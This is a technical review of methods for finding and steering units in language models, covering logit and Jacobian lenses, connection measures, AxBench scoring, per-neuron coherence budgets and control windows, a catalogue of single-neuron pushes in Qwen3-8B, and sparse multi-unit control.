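The logit lens misses little near the end of the model, where few layers remain. In early layers it can mislead, even when its list of top tokens looks sensible. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give the example of a layer 1 feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on the words "cleared" and "clearing", and whose top tokens include "cleared", "clearing" and "clearance". Liu and colleagues observed more widely that in shallow layers, the projected tokens often repeat whatever made the feature fire. A list of related words is therefore weak evidence that an early unit makes the model say them.

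### The J-lens

A more accurate projection includes the later layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, do this with a Jacobian. This is a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in every entry of the final stream for a small change in any entry of an earlier one. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it:

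J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then turns an activation h into a score for every token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. To read a unit, one replaces h with the unit's write vector.

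The J-lens is closely related to the gradients of the previous section. For a single prompt, the Jacobian gives the first-order effect of a write vector on every token's logit at once. Averaging over prompts keeps only the general tendency. This helps in finding a unit that works across many prompts, but it can hide an effect that depends on context. A unit that promotes "are" after plural subjects and suppresses it equally after singular ones could have an average effect of zero. Like the gradient, the J-lens is reliable only for small pushes.

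Gurnee and colleagues report that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and that the J-lens still gives readable words at earlier depths where the logit lens does not. In about the first third of the model, the J-lens output is also mostly noise. They prefer both lenses to the tuned lens, an older method that trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final predictions, and so tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps. The J-lens needs its own matrices for each model, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers fitted versions for open models.

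The J-lens also gives a direction in the stream for each token, and the team tested whether these directions cause the model to say the matching token. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the stream's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials.

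J-lens directions are computed for words, not units, so a unit's write vector may align with them only slightly. In a further test, the team took vectors that represent whole concepts and split each into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The combination made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new word in the top five in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent. The part of a vector that J-lens directions capture can therefore be small and still have most of the effect, at least when the task is to name a word. Effects that can't be named with a single token, such as a change of style, are harder to find this way.

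### Following the connections to later units

A unit affects the output partly through later units, so its connections to them also help show what it does. The basic measure of a connection is its virtual weight, the dot product of the unit's write vector with the later unit's read vector. If this weight is large and positive, raising the first unit tends to raise the second.

Virtual weights alone can be misleading because many units have strong connections to units that are never active on the same text. Anthropic's interpretability team uses a measure called TWERA, which weights each connection by how much the two units are active together on real text. This lowers the ranking of strong connections between units that are rarely active together.

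*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) applies TWERA to features of a cross-layer transcoder. This is a learned dictionary whose features read the stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. In the paper's first example, the prompt is "What is the color of grass?" Two features, A and B, fire on the same token and sit in similar middle layers. Both fire on text about green, and the logit lens gives green-related words for both. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A had no effect.

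Features A and B have different connections. Feature A leads to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character strings that represent colours on web pages. Feature B leads to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The team therefore predicted that feature A would matter when the answer is a colour code. When they asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

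To see whether connections help more generally, they collected 10 groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, suppressing one particular feature changed the answer to a given prompt and suppressing the others did not. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features from most to least likely to work, varying the information it received and the order of the features. The score for each ranking was

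normalised rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and logit-lens tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Activating text was little better than guessing, and the logit lens added almost nothing. Both were bound to do badly because the team chose features that look alike by these two descriptions. Connections helped more, but only modestly. In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the correct feature ranked about 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means it ranked about 2.1. There were only ten groups, so moving the correct feature from last to first in one of them would improve the average score by 0.1, about as much as the entire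 gain in the table. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. They expect the method to extend to anything with a vector in the residual stream, which would include neurons, but they tested only dictionary features.

### One push on a neutral prompt

A unit's weights and connections give predictions about its effect, which a single push can test. Arad and colleagues built a quick test of this kind for sparse-autoencoder features. It takes the feature's 20 top tokens under the logit lens as a list L, then computes one score comparing L with the feature's input and another comparing L with its output.

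The input score uses a set T of tokens on which the feature fires most strongly:

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the experimenter raises the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature on that prompt. Among the tokens in L, one then has the best rank r in the model's prediction, and its probability is p. With |V| tokens in the vocabulary, the calculation is

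P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

output score = P with the push − P without it

The rank has little influence. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, even a rank of 1,000 multiplies p by 0.996. On a neutral prompt, the probability of the best token on the list is near zero before the push, so the output score is close to that token's probability after the push.

Arad and colleagues call a feature with a high input score an input feature and one with a high output score an output feature. An input feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has "primary" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. At a medium strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher. At a high strength, it repeated "school". The push made the model continue as if the word "primary" had just appeared in the text. An output feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, an input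 score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At this feature's best strength, the model wrote of "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At a high strength, it only repeated "hair", so even a feature with a high output score can be pushed too hard.

The team scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. A few features scored high on both, but these often steered towards a word that follows the one on the feature's list. For example, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list repeatedly produced "lenses".

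To test whether the output score helps with choosing features, the team had the model continue 50 neutral openings for up to 20 tokens and counted how many tokens from L appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and raised the average by about 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. Choosing features from later layers gave an average of about 0.8, so the score adds information beyond layer depth.

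This result is partly circular, because the output score and the success count both depend on the same 20 tokens. A feature that reliably changed the verb's number or the language of the answer could fail on both measures if its 20 tokens didn't include the right words. The test also only pushes units upward, so it can miss units that are useful when suppressed.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, avoid the word list. They raise a feature once and measure how much the distribution over the next token changes:

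C = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k likeliest tokens)

ΔC = C with the push − C without it

The method selects the features whose ΔC is furthest from zero in either direction. This finds features with large effects but does not identify which tokens become more likely. Even the sign of ΔC is hard to interpret, because C can rise both when the probabilities spread out and when one token takes nearly all the probability.

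### AxBench

Counting words is a crude way to judge steering, since a model that only repeats "hair" would score highly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that also checks the quality of the text. It contains 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, taken from Neuronpedia's labels for sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, the steered model responds to ten everyday instructions. The benchmark uses five to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other five to measure the result.

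A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with 1, 1 and 2 points scores 1.2. One with 2, 2 and 0 points scores 0, so repeating "hair" earns nothing.

Sparse-autoencoder features scored only 0.165 averaged over the four layers, compared with 0.239 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.894 for prompting the model to include the concept. Wu and colleagues also found that increasing the strength steadily lowered the instruction score for every steering method. The concept score mostly kept rising with strength in the later layers, but rose and then fell in the earlier ones. The best strength is therefore a compromise between expressing the concept and answering the question.

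They attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which are generated automatically and often describe single words. They therefore tried choosing, for each concept, the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score did not improve, going from 0.165 to 0.157.

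Wang and colleagues found a similarly weak link across 90 autoencoders that they trained on three models. They rated each autoencoder by how well a language model could use each feature's description to predict which texts would activate that feature. The rank correlation between this rating and the steering score was 0.30, which means that in about 65 per cent of pairs, the autoencoder with the higher rating also steered better.

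### Whether filtering removes the hard concepts

Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench underrates sparse autoencoders because it includes so many input features. They repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B without features that had low output scores.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
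| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over the published result, but much of the gain came before any filtering. The repeat run, which used a different judge and a different sample of instructions, scored 0.387 at layer 31 with all features included, compared with 0.140 in the published result. The strictest filter then added 0.083 at layer 31 and 0.253 at layer 20. The best filtered scores are still about half as high as those from prompting.

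The comparison with prompting is also uneven, because the filtered rows in the table cover only the surviving concepts, while the prompting row covers all 500. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. Suppose half of the concepts score 0.1 and half score 0.5, for an average of 0.3. Dropping the lower half raises the average to 0.5 without improving any feature. If the dropped concepts are hard for every method, prompting would also score higher on those that remain. Arad and colleagues report neither the number of surviving concepts nor prompting's score on them, so we can't tell how many of the removed concepts were also hard for other methods.

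Two other studies show how strong such selection effects can be. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), at least one randomly chosen vector passed a filter for consistent steering in each of seven combinations of model and layer. In five of those combinations, the vectors that passed beat the difference-in-means baseline. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) applied a minimum quality standard to AxBench. Making the standard stricter increased the apparent gains of two methods because it excluded concepts that those methods handled poorly.

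Later tests of the output score disagree. Liu and colleagues tried it on 500 concepts in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and found no gain over using all features. A filter based on their own descriptions of input and output did better: averaged over different numbers of retained concepts, its score was 23 per cent above the unfiltered one. Both filters used the same generated texts and the same judge, which makes the comparison between them fairer, though they could still retain concepts of different difficulty. In contrast, Wang and colleagues found clear gains on three models, including Gemma-2-2B:

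| Features included | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by ΔC | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

They used their own autoencoders and different layers, which may explain the disagreement over Gemma-2-2B. They also tried several subsets of features for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated. These tests are sensitive to small choices. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the rule for picking the steering strength raised the average on the same texts from 0.105 to 0.140.

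Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, come closer to a fair comparison with prompting because they ran both methods on the same concepts. They replaced the automatic labels with tags from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They matched each tag to features that fire on posts with that tag, removed those with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. On several topics, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench. Prompting still did better than the features. It also scored higher on these concepts than on AxBench's, possibly because the labels were simpler, so a fair test has to use the same concepts for both methods.

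When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, steering became only slightly worse. Using careful labels based on firing alone, they had already found features that mostly promote what they detect. This is compatible with the proof by Guo and colleagues that firing cannot guarantee an effect, because the proof does not rule out that features often promote what they detect in practice.

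## How strongly a single unit can be pushed

Gradients, projections and test pushes can show which unit to push and in which direction. The experimenter still has to choose a strength, and in many experiments the convention is to push every unit by the same fixed amount. If that amount is too small for a unit, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model repeats a phrase or produces scrambled text. In both cases the experimenter may reject a unit that would have worked at another strength.

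No single steering strength suits every unit, because the length of the residual stream varies with the layer and the model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* points out that a fixed strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Its method therefore adds a vector whose length is a set fraction of the stream's current length, with fractions tested from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu applies the same idea to single neurons and uses it to build a theory of when a push works.

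### How a push turns the stream

Let r be the residual stream just after the neuron's layer, v the neuron's write vector, and t the amount added to the neuron's activation. Steering changes the stream from r to r + tv. Normalisation rescales the stream to a standard length before each later attention or MLP block, so only the stream's direction affects that block's output.

Liu therefore describes a push by how closely the new stream points along v. The measure is cos θ, the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. Before any push it is usually close to 0, because unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular. The vectors r and tv then form the two shorter sides of a right triangle, and r + tv is the longest side. Writing ‖r‖ for the length of r, this gives

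cos θ = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²)

Dividing the top and bottom by ‖r‖ leaves a formula with a single variable, g:

g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The variable g is the length of the added vector relative to the length of the stream. Liu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, had already used the same kind of ratio for whole MLPs, comparing what an MLP adds with what bypasses it. The push at which g equals 1 is the coherence budget:

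B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

A push equal to the budget B adds a vector of the same length as the stream. Dividing any push t by B puts it on the common scale, g = t/B.

| g | cos θ | Turn away from the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 11° |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 56° |
| 3 | 0.95 | 72° |

Suppose an experimenter uses t = 100 everywhere, and ‖v‖ is always 0.5. The push turns the stream by 14° where the stream has length 200, by 45° where it has length 50, and by 63° where it has length 25.

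Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This mainly confirms that the vectors start out nearly perpendicular, since the rest is arithmetic. A neuron that is already very active on the prompt can be an exception. If the starting value of cos θ is c₀, the formula becomes

cos θ = (c₀ + g) / √(1 + 2c₀g + g²)

With c₀ = 0.2, a push of g = 0.3 gives 0.45, but the same push in the opposite direction gives only −0.10. Equal and opposite pushes on such a neuron therefore have effects of different sizes.

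### When the push overrides the prompt

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved what happens when the push becomes very large. The later layers read a normalised stream, so their outputs stay within fixed bounds while tv keeps growing. Eventually the final stream points almost exactly along v, and the logits approach

W_U norm(v)

which is the logit lens applied to v, with the final normalisation included. The prompt does not appear in this expression. If the experimenter pushes every token position in this way, the model makes the same prediction at every position, which explains why it repeats itself. When the team steered models strongly towards mathematics, the likeliest next tokens included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean", whatever the prompt had been about.

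For weaker pushes, Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a much simpler model without layers or normalisation. As the strength grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at higher strengths than others, so there is a range of strengths at which the concept is likely but the probability has not yet concentrated on a few tokens. For weak pushes, the increase in loss on ordinary text is proportional to the square of the strength. There is no linear term because the simple model already fits its training data perfectly, so no small push can improve it.

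Tests on eleven language models mostly agreed with these predictions. In some cases the concept became less frequent over part of the range because punctuation took its place. The experiments used difference-in-means vectors, but the result about very strong pushes applies to any direction, including a single neuron's write vector.

### The control window

Liu marks two values of cos θ. The behaviour changes at the trigger, and the text breaks down at the collapse ceiling. If the trigger is below the ceiling, a push in the control window between them changes the behaviour and leaves the text coherent. If the trigger is above the ceiling, the window is closed, because any push strong enough to change the behaviour also breaks the text.

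If the stream has length 50 and the write vector has length 0.5, then B = 100. If the trigger is at cos θ = 0.3, solving the formula for g gives 0.3/√(1 − 0.09), or about 0.31, so the behaviour changes at t ≈ 31. In Llama 3.1 8B the text breaks down at 1.46B on average, which is t ≈ 146. Any strength between these two values would show control, but an experimenter who tests only t = 20 will conclude that the neuron does nothing, and one who tests only t = 200 will conclude that it only destroys the text.

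Liu measured windows of this kind for neurons that select an arithmetic operator or the output language:

| Model and layer | Effect of the push | Trigger | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Multiplies instead of adding | 0.3–0.4 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, layer 16 | Multiplies instead of adding | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 25 | Answers in Chinese instead of English | 0.32 | 0.84 |

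Llama normally completes "3 + 4 =" with the sum, but inside the window it rewrites the problem as a multiplication and gives 12. A program can check this result exactly, so nobody has to judge the text. The language neuron made Qwen3-4B answer all 12 test questions in Chinese, even when the prompt asked for English only. A collapsed model that repeats one Chinese character would also seem to have switched language, so Liu counted a switch only if the answer contained enough different characters.

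The Llama neuron and the Qwen3-4B neuron change the behaviour only when pushed in the negative direction, but a strong enough positive push can still break the text. An experimenter therefore has to use the same direction to measure both the weakest push that changes the behaviour and the strongest push that leaves the text intact. Otherwise, a breakdown in the positive direction can hide a usable range in the negative direction.

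The trigger also depends on how much text the model writes. With cos θ at 0.28, and between 0.3 and 0.7, the language neuron changed the language from the first token. At 0.20 the switch came only after 96 tokens, so a test that stopped after ten tokens would have put the trigger too high. For the Llama operator neuron, the product never appeared within the first six tokens at any of 13 strengths. It first appeared at the eighth token, and pushing harder did not make it appear earlier.

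Liu tested whether any strong push would do the same by pushing ten random neurons from the same layer as each of these two, with similar budgets. None changed the operator or the language, and the answers were still correct sums or fluent English, so the effects are specific to the chosen neurons. But with only ten neurons per layer, the test can't rule out that as many as a quarter of the layer's neurons would have the same effect.

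When the push stopped partway through an answer, the operator usually returned to addition, but the language mostly stayed Chinese. A separate test suggests that the Chinese text already written was enough to maintain the language. When an answer opened in Chinese and the model continued it without any push, the model stayed in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

### Where the text breaks down

To measure how far neurons can generally be pushed, Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each of several models until the output degenerated. Liu measured this by the share of two-word sequences in the output that are distinct, and set 0.30 as the minimum for coherent text. For example, a three-word phrase repeated ten times contains 29 two-word sequences but only three distinct ones, a share of 0.10. The collapse coefficient is the push at which the share falls below 0.30, divided by B.

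| Model | Average collapse coefficient | Equivalent cos θ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Seven of the eight models break down when the added vector is 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream, but Gemma-3 breaks down when the vector is less than a third as long as the stream. In Gemma-3, a single entry accounts for nearly all of the stream's length. Liu argues that the other entries, which most of the model's computation depends on, are therefore small, and that a push can overwhelm them even when it is short compared with the whole stream.

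This explanation works for Gemma-3 but does not hold in general. Phi-3.5 also concentrates its length in a few entries, about five, yet it is as robust as the Qwen models. Across the eight models, the coefficient tends to be higher where more entries share the length, but the correlation is not statistically significant.

Neurons also vary a good deal around these averages. In Llama, the standard deviation between neurons is 29 per cent of the average, so for the neuron with B = 100, a breakdown anywhere from about 100 to 190 would not be unusual.

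### Predicting the window in advance

Liu acknowledges that the rule that control exists when the trigger is below the ceiling is close to a definition. It becomes a theory only if someone can work out both values before pushing the neuron. Liu estimated the ceiling by adjusting the model's average collapse coefficient for depth, so a new family of models needs its own calibration first. B converts this ceiling into a push, and calculating B needs only the weights and one ordinary run of the model. Liu had no formula for the trigger and used typical values for the kind of behaviour.

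The test covered 15 neurons connected with refusal, rather than arithmetic or language, in five models. Liu recorded every prediction before pushing the neurons. The predicted ceilings were off by an average of 0.14 on the cos θ scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23). For neurons in the first 80 per cent of the layers, the error was about 0.07.

These errors in cos θ lead to large errors in the predicted strength at breakdown, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. In the example with B = 100, the predicted ceiling is cos θ = 0.83. An error of 0.14 would put the breakdown anywhere from t ≈ 94 to t ≈ 370, and an error of 0.07 would put it anywhere from about 115 to about 200. The prediction is good enough to choose a range of strengths to test, but not to choose a strength close to the limit.

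The predictions of whether each window would be open or closed were right for 11 of the 15 neurons. Ten of the windows were open, so predicting "open" every time would have been right for 10. Liu therefore treats the ceiling error, not this count, as the main result. Liu also classes a window as closed if the neuron shows no response at any coherent strength, so the theory's own rules keep such cases from counting against the law.

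### How a window closes

In the simplest case, the ceiling is below the trigger. Gemma-3's ceiling of 0.30 would leave almost no room even for the operator and language triggers in the table, although those come from other models.

A second obstacle in Gemma-3 is that its extra normalisation caps how much a neuron's activation can add to the stream. However high Liu set the activation, cos θ never exceeded 0.19, which corresponds to adding a vector about a fifth as long as the stream. Adding the write vector directly can raise cos θ to 0.9, but the text breaks down long before that.

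A neuron can also be too near the end of the model for any push to change behaviour before the text breaks down. Liu found such neurons in the last layers of two Qwen models, where too few layers remained for the push to take effect. This accounted for two of the four wrong predictions.

For some behaviours, there may be no single neuron that works reliably at any push strength. Liu pushed 1,200 neurons in Llama to find one that would make it answer in JSON, a structured data format, and found none. A wider search tested 57,344 neurons for pushes that raised the logit of JSON's opening bracket. Pushing several of the best candidates made Llama start its answers with a bracket, but none produced valid JSON on more than one prompt in four. An ordinary request for JSON worked every time.

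### Length still matters

Liu's scale ignores the length of the pushed stream. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether this is justified, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as positive sentiment from the stream's activation vectors. The classifiers did almost as well when every vector was rescaled to length one, but little better than chance when given only the lengths. This supports the view that a vector's direction encodes the concept.

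They then steered the models with difference-in-means vectors and varied direction and length separately. If s is the steering vector scaled to length one, and u is the part of the stream's original direction perpendicular to s, also scaled to length one, the new stream is

β‖r‖ × (γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here γ is the target value of cos θ, and β multiplies the length. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The change in length altered the steering effect by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Two pushes with the same cos θ can therefore produce text of very different quality.

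This is compatible with normalisation, which removes the length only from the copy of the stream each layer reads. The stream itself keeps its length, so the outputs that later layers add to it change its direction less when it is longer. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the extra length also leaves more room for information unrelated to the steered concept.

Adding a vector, as Liu does, lengthens the stream. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, the length grows by a factor of √(1 + g²), which is 1.4 at cos θ = 0.7. Aparin and Gaintseva found that at high values of γ, addition damaged the text less than a rotation that kept the length fixed, so Liu's ceilings shouldn't be used for methods that rotate the stream.

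They also found that the stream's length varies much more from one text to another in Gemma than in most Llama and Qwen models. A fixed push therefore turns the stream by different amounts in different texts, so a single value of B is a rougher guide for Gemma. They steered at only one layer per model and did not test single neurons.

### Neurons that steer despite a near-zero gradient

An experimenter has to find the right neuron before choosing how hard to push it, and Liu reports that gradients would have missed both the operator neuron and the language neuron. In one comparison of 61 neurons, the Llama operator neuron ranked last by gradient, with a slope no larger than noise. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few per cent for its behaviour. Liu attributes these low rankings to curvature, as in the earlier example of a unit with zero slope whose effect grows with the square of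 the push. The operator neuron ranked first among the 61 by second derivative.

Liu limits the claim to the gradient of a next-token measure at the model's current state, which excludes integrated gradients and measures based on longer text. High curvature also can't be used to find such neurons. In a search through 200 neurons in two Qwen models, some had up to six times the curvature of the Llama neuron, but pushing them did not change the operator.

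The paper's appendix weakens the claim further. Liu's early fits averaged pushes in both directions, which hid a first-order response in the direction that works. When the fit included only that direction, the language neuron's effect on the first token predicted a trigger of about 0.25, close to the measured 0.30.

Part of the problem with the operator neuron is that the behaviour measure is based on the first token, while the product appears about eight tokens into the answer. When Liu compared the log-probabilities of the complete answers, the push raised the product's log-probability relative to the sum's from −3.5 to about −0.4. A gradient of such a measure, like the one used earlier for verse and prose, might have detected the neuron, but Liu did not test this. Liu also cautions that the two answers differ in length, which also affects their probabilities.

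Verb agreement is a case where gradients do find the right neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 in Llama 3.1 8B. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, started from a RelP ranking in Pythia-1B, which has 131,072 neurons, and reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head. They tested circuits by activation patching between matching sentences, such as one with "The keys" and one with "The key". If G is the model's preference for the singular verb, measured as a difference in log-probability, the score is

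sufficiency = (G before − G after the swap) / (G on the singular sentence − G on the plural sentence)

Suppose G is 3.5 on the singular sentence and −3.5 on the plural one, a difference of 7. If swapping the circuit's activations lowers G from 3.5 to −0.7, a drop of 4.2, sufficiency is 4.2/7, or 0.6. The small circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia.

The two sets of results come from very different interventions. Yao and colleagues changed several neurons together, by no more than they normally differ between two sentences, and measured the effect on the next token. The gradient is most reliable under these conditions. Liu used a single neuron and had to add a vector nearly a third as long as the whole stream to reach a trigger of 0.3. In the arithmetic case, the effect appeared only several tokens later.

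The state-capital neuron that Arora and colleagues steered falls in between, because it had a high gradient-based score and steering it alone worked with its activation kept between zero and twice its normal value. Gradients thus seem good for finding neurons that the model already relies on for a prompt, but they are less reliable for finding neurons that steer only when pushed far beyond their normal range.

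### Pushing every neuron in one model

*What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, an online catalogue published by Neuron Persona Library in October 2026, applies pushes on this scale to each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons separately, once up and once down, and lists the model's replies to "Who are you?" Without a push, the model introduces itself as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 per cent, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7 pushed up, for example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

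The catalogue calculates the amount added to the activation as

t = ±α × ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

Here ‖r‖ is the median length of the stream over the prompt's tokens, excluding the first. Since ‖r‖/‖v‖ is the coherence budget, α is the same quantity as g. The creators started at α = 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the coherent reply with the highest α. These strengths correspond to cos θ values of 0.78, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.45. The starting value of 1.25 is just below the average collapse coefficient of 1.37 that Liu measured in the smaller Qwen3-4B. The project generated 1,891,603 replies, about 2.1 per push, so many pushes at 1.25 must have produced incoherent replies.

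The procedure starts with the strongest push and stops at the first coherent reply, so it does not find the weakest push that changes the answer. A neuron that changes the answer at 0.5 might also change it at 0.1, but the catalogue does not include a test at that strength.

The Neuron Persona Library lists further limits. It used only one prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies change when the same prompts run in different batches, because tiny numerical differences can alter the text. Clear personas were more stable. When 580 of them were rerun in three arrangements, 536 reappeared.

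The method includes no comparison with random directions. At these strengths the added vector is 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as the stream, and a random vector of that length might also change how the model describes itself. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 34,220 replies how many neurons are specifically connected to the model's identity.

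## Choosing units and setting their strengths

A catalogue of single pushes records what happens when each neuron gets the same treatment. Someone who wants to use steering usually starts instead with a change they want on several prompts. One unit may have a large effect on the first prompt and none on the second, while another works on both but also disturbs unrelated text. The experimenter has to find a few units, and a strength for each, that together approximate the desired change.

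### What a set of units can reach

Engineers face a similar problem when they decide where to put the motors on a machine. In control theory, a system is controllable if its inputs can take it from any state to any other. Often only the outputs matter and the inputs have limits, so engineers ask which outputs they can produce within those limits.

For steering, the inputs are the strengths of the pushes, and the outputs are the values of the behaviour measure m on each prompt. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, builds a selection method on this idea. The method starts with a table G of first-order effects, which has a row for each prompt and a column for each candidate unit. Each entry is the derivative of m with respect to that unit's activation. If s is the list of strengths, then

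predicted changes in m = G s

For each prompt, this multiplies each unit's strength by its entry in the table and adds up the results. The strengths are the same for all prompts, which limits what a small set of units can do. If a single unit moves the first prompt four times as far as the second, no strength will move both equally. Eight units allow more combinations, but they can't meet 64 different requests on 64 prompts unless the requests happen to fit the pattern of the units' effects.

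Let q be the list of requested changes, each of which is the target value of m minus its current value. Zhang measures how close a set of units can get to q by

χ = smallest possible ‖q − G s‖ / ‖q‖

where s can be any list of strengths within a set limit. If χ is 0, the units can produce the requested change exactly, at least according to the first-order estimates. If it is 1, they can do no better than leaving the model alone.

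The limit applies to what Zhang calls energy, the average squared length of the vectors added to the model's activations. For units in different layers this is

E = s₁²‖v₁‖² + s₂²‖v₂‖² + …

If two units write to the same place, their vectors add before being squared. Two parallel vectors of length one then have an energy of 4 instead of 2.

Limiting the energy also limits the error of the estimates. Zhang proves that the gap between the predicted and true changes is at most half the energy times a bound on the model's curvature. This extends the term ½βt² for a single push to several units. The proof assumes the curvature bound is given, so an experimenter can't determine from the proof alone how much energy is safe in a particular model.

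### From the table to a set of strengths

Leaving out some constants that average over prompts, the method looks for the strengths that minimise

‖q − G s‖² + μ‖H s‖² + λE

using at most k units and an energy of at most κ. H is a second table like G, but for prompts that have nothing to do with the task. The middle term therefore penalises predicted changes where there should be none, and μ sets how heavily they count. The last term favours weaker pushes even when the energy is below the limit.

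Once the units are chosen, finding the best strengths is a routine calculation. Finding the best set of units is much harder, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight units from 1,000. Zhang uses two greedy methods, which add one unit at a time.

The first, Driver-OMP, adapts orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing technique. At each step, it adds the unit whose effects best match the part of the requested change that is still missing, then recalculates the strengths of all the units chosen so far.

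The second, Coverage-Driver, scores a unit by the share of each prompt's request that it meets at strength 1. Once the chosen units fully meet a prompt's request, further units add nothing to the score for that prompt, so the method favours units that help with requests not yet fully met. Adding units greedily guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible predicted coverage for the same number of units. The guarantee does not extend to the model's real response.

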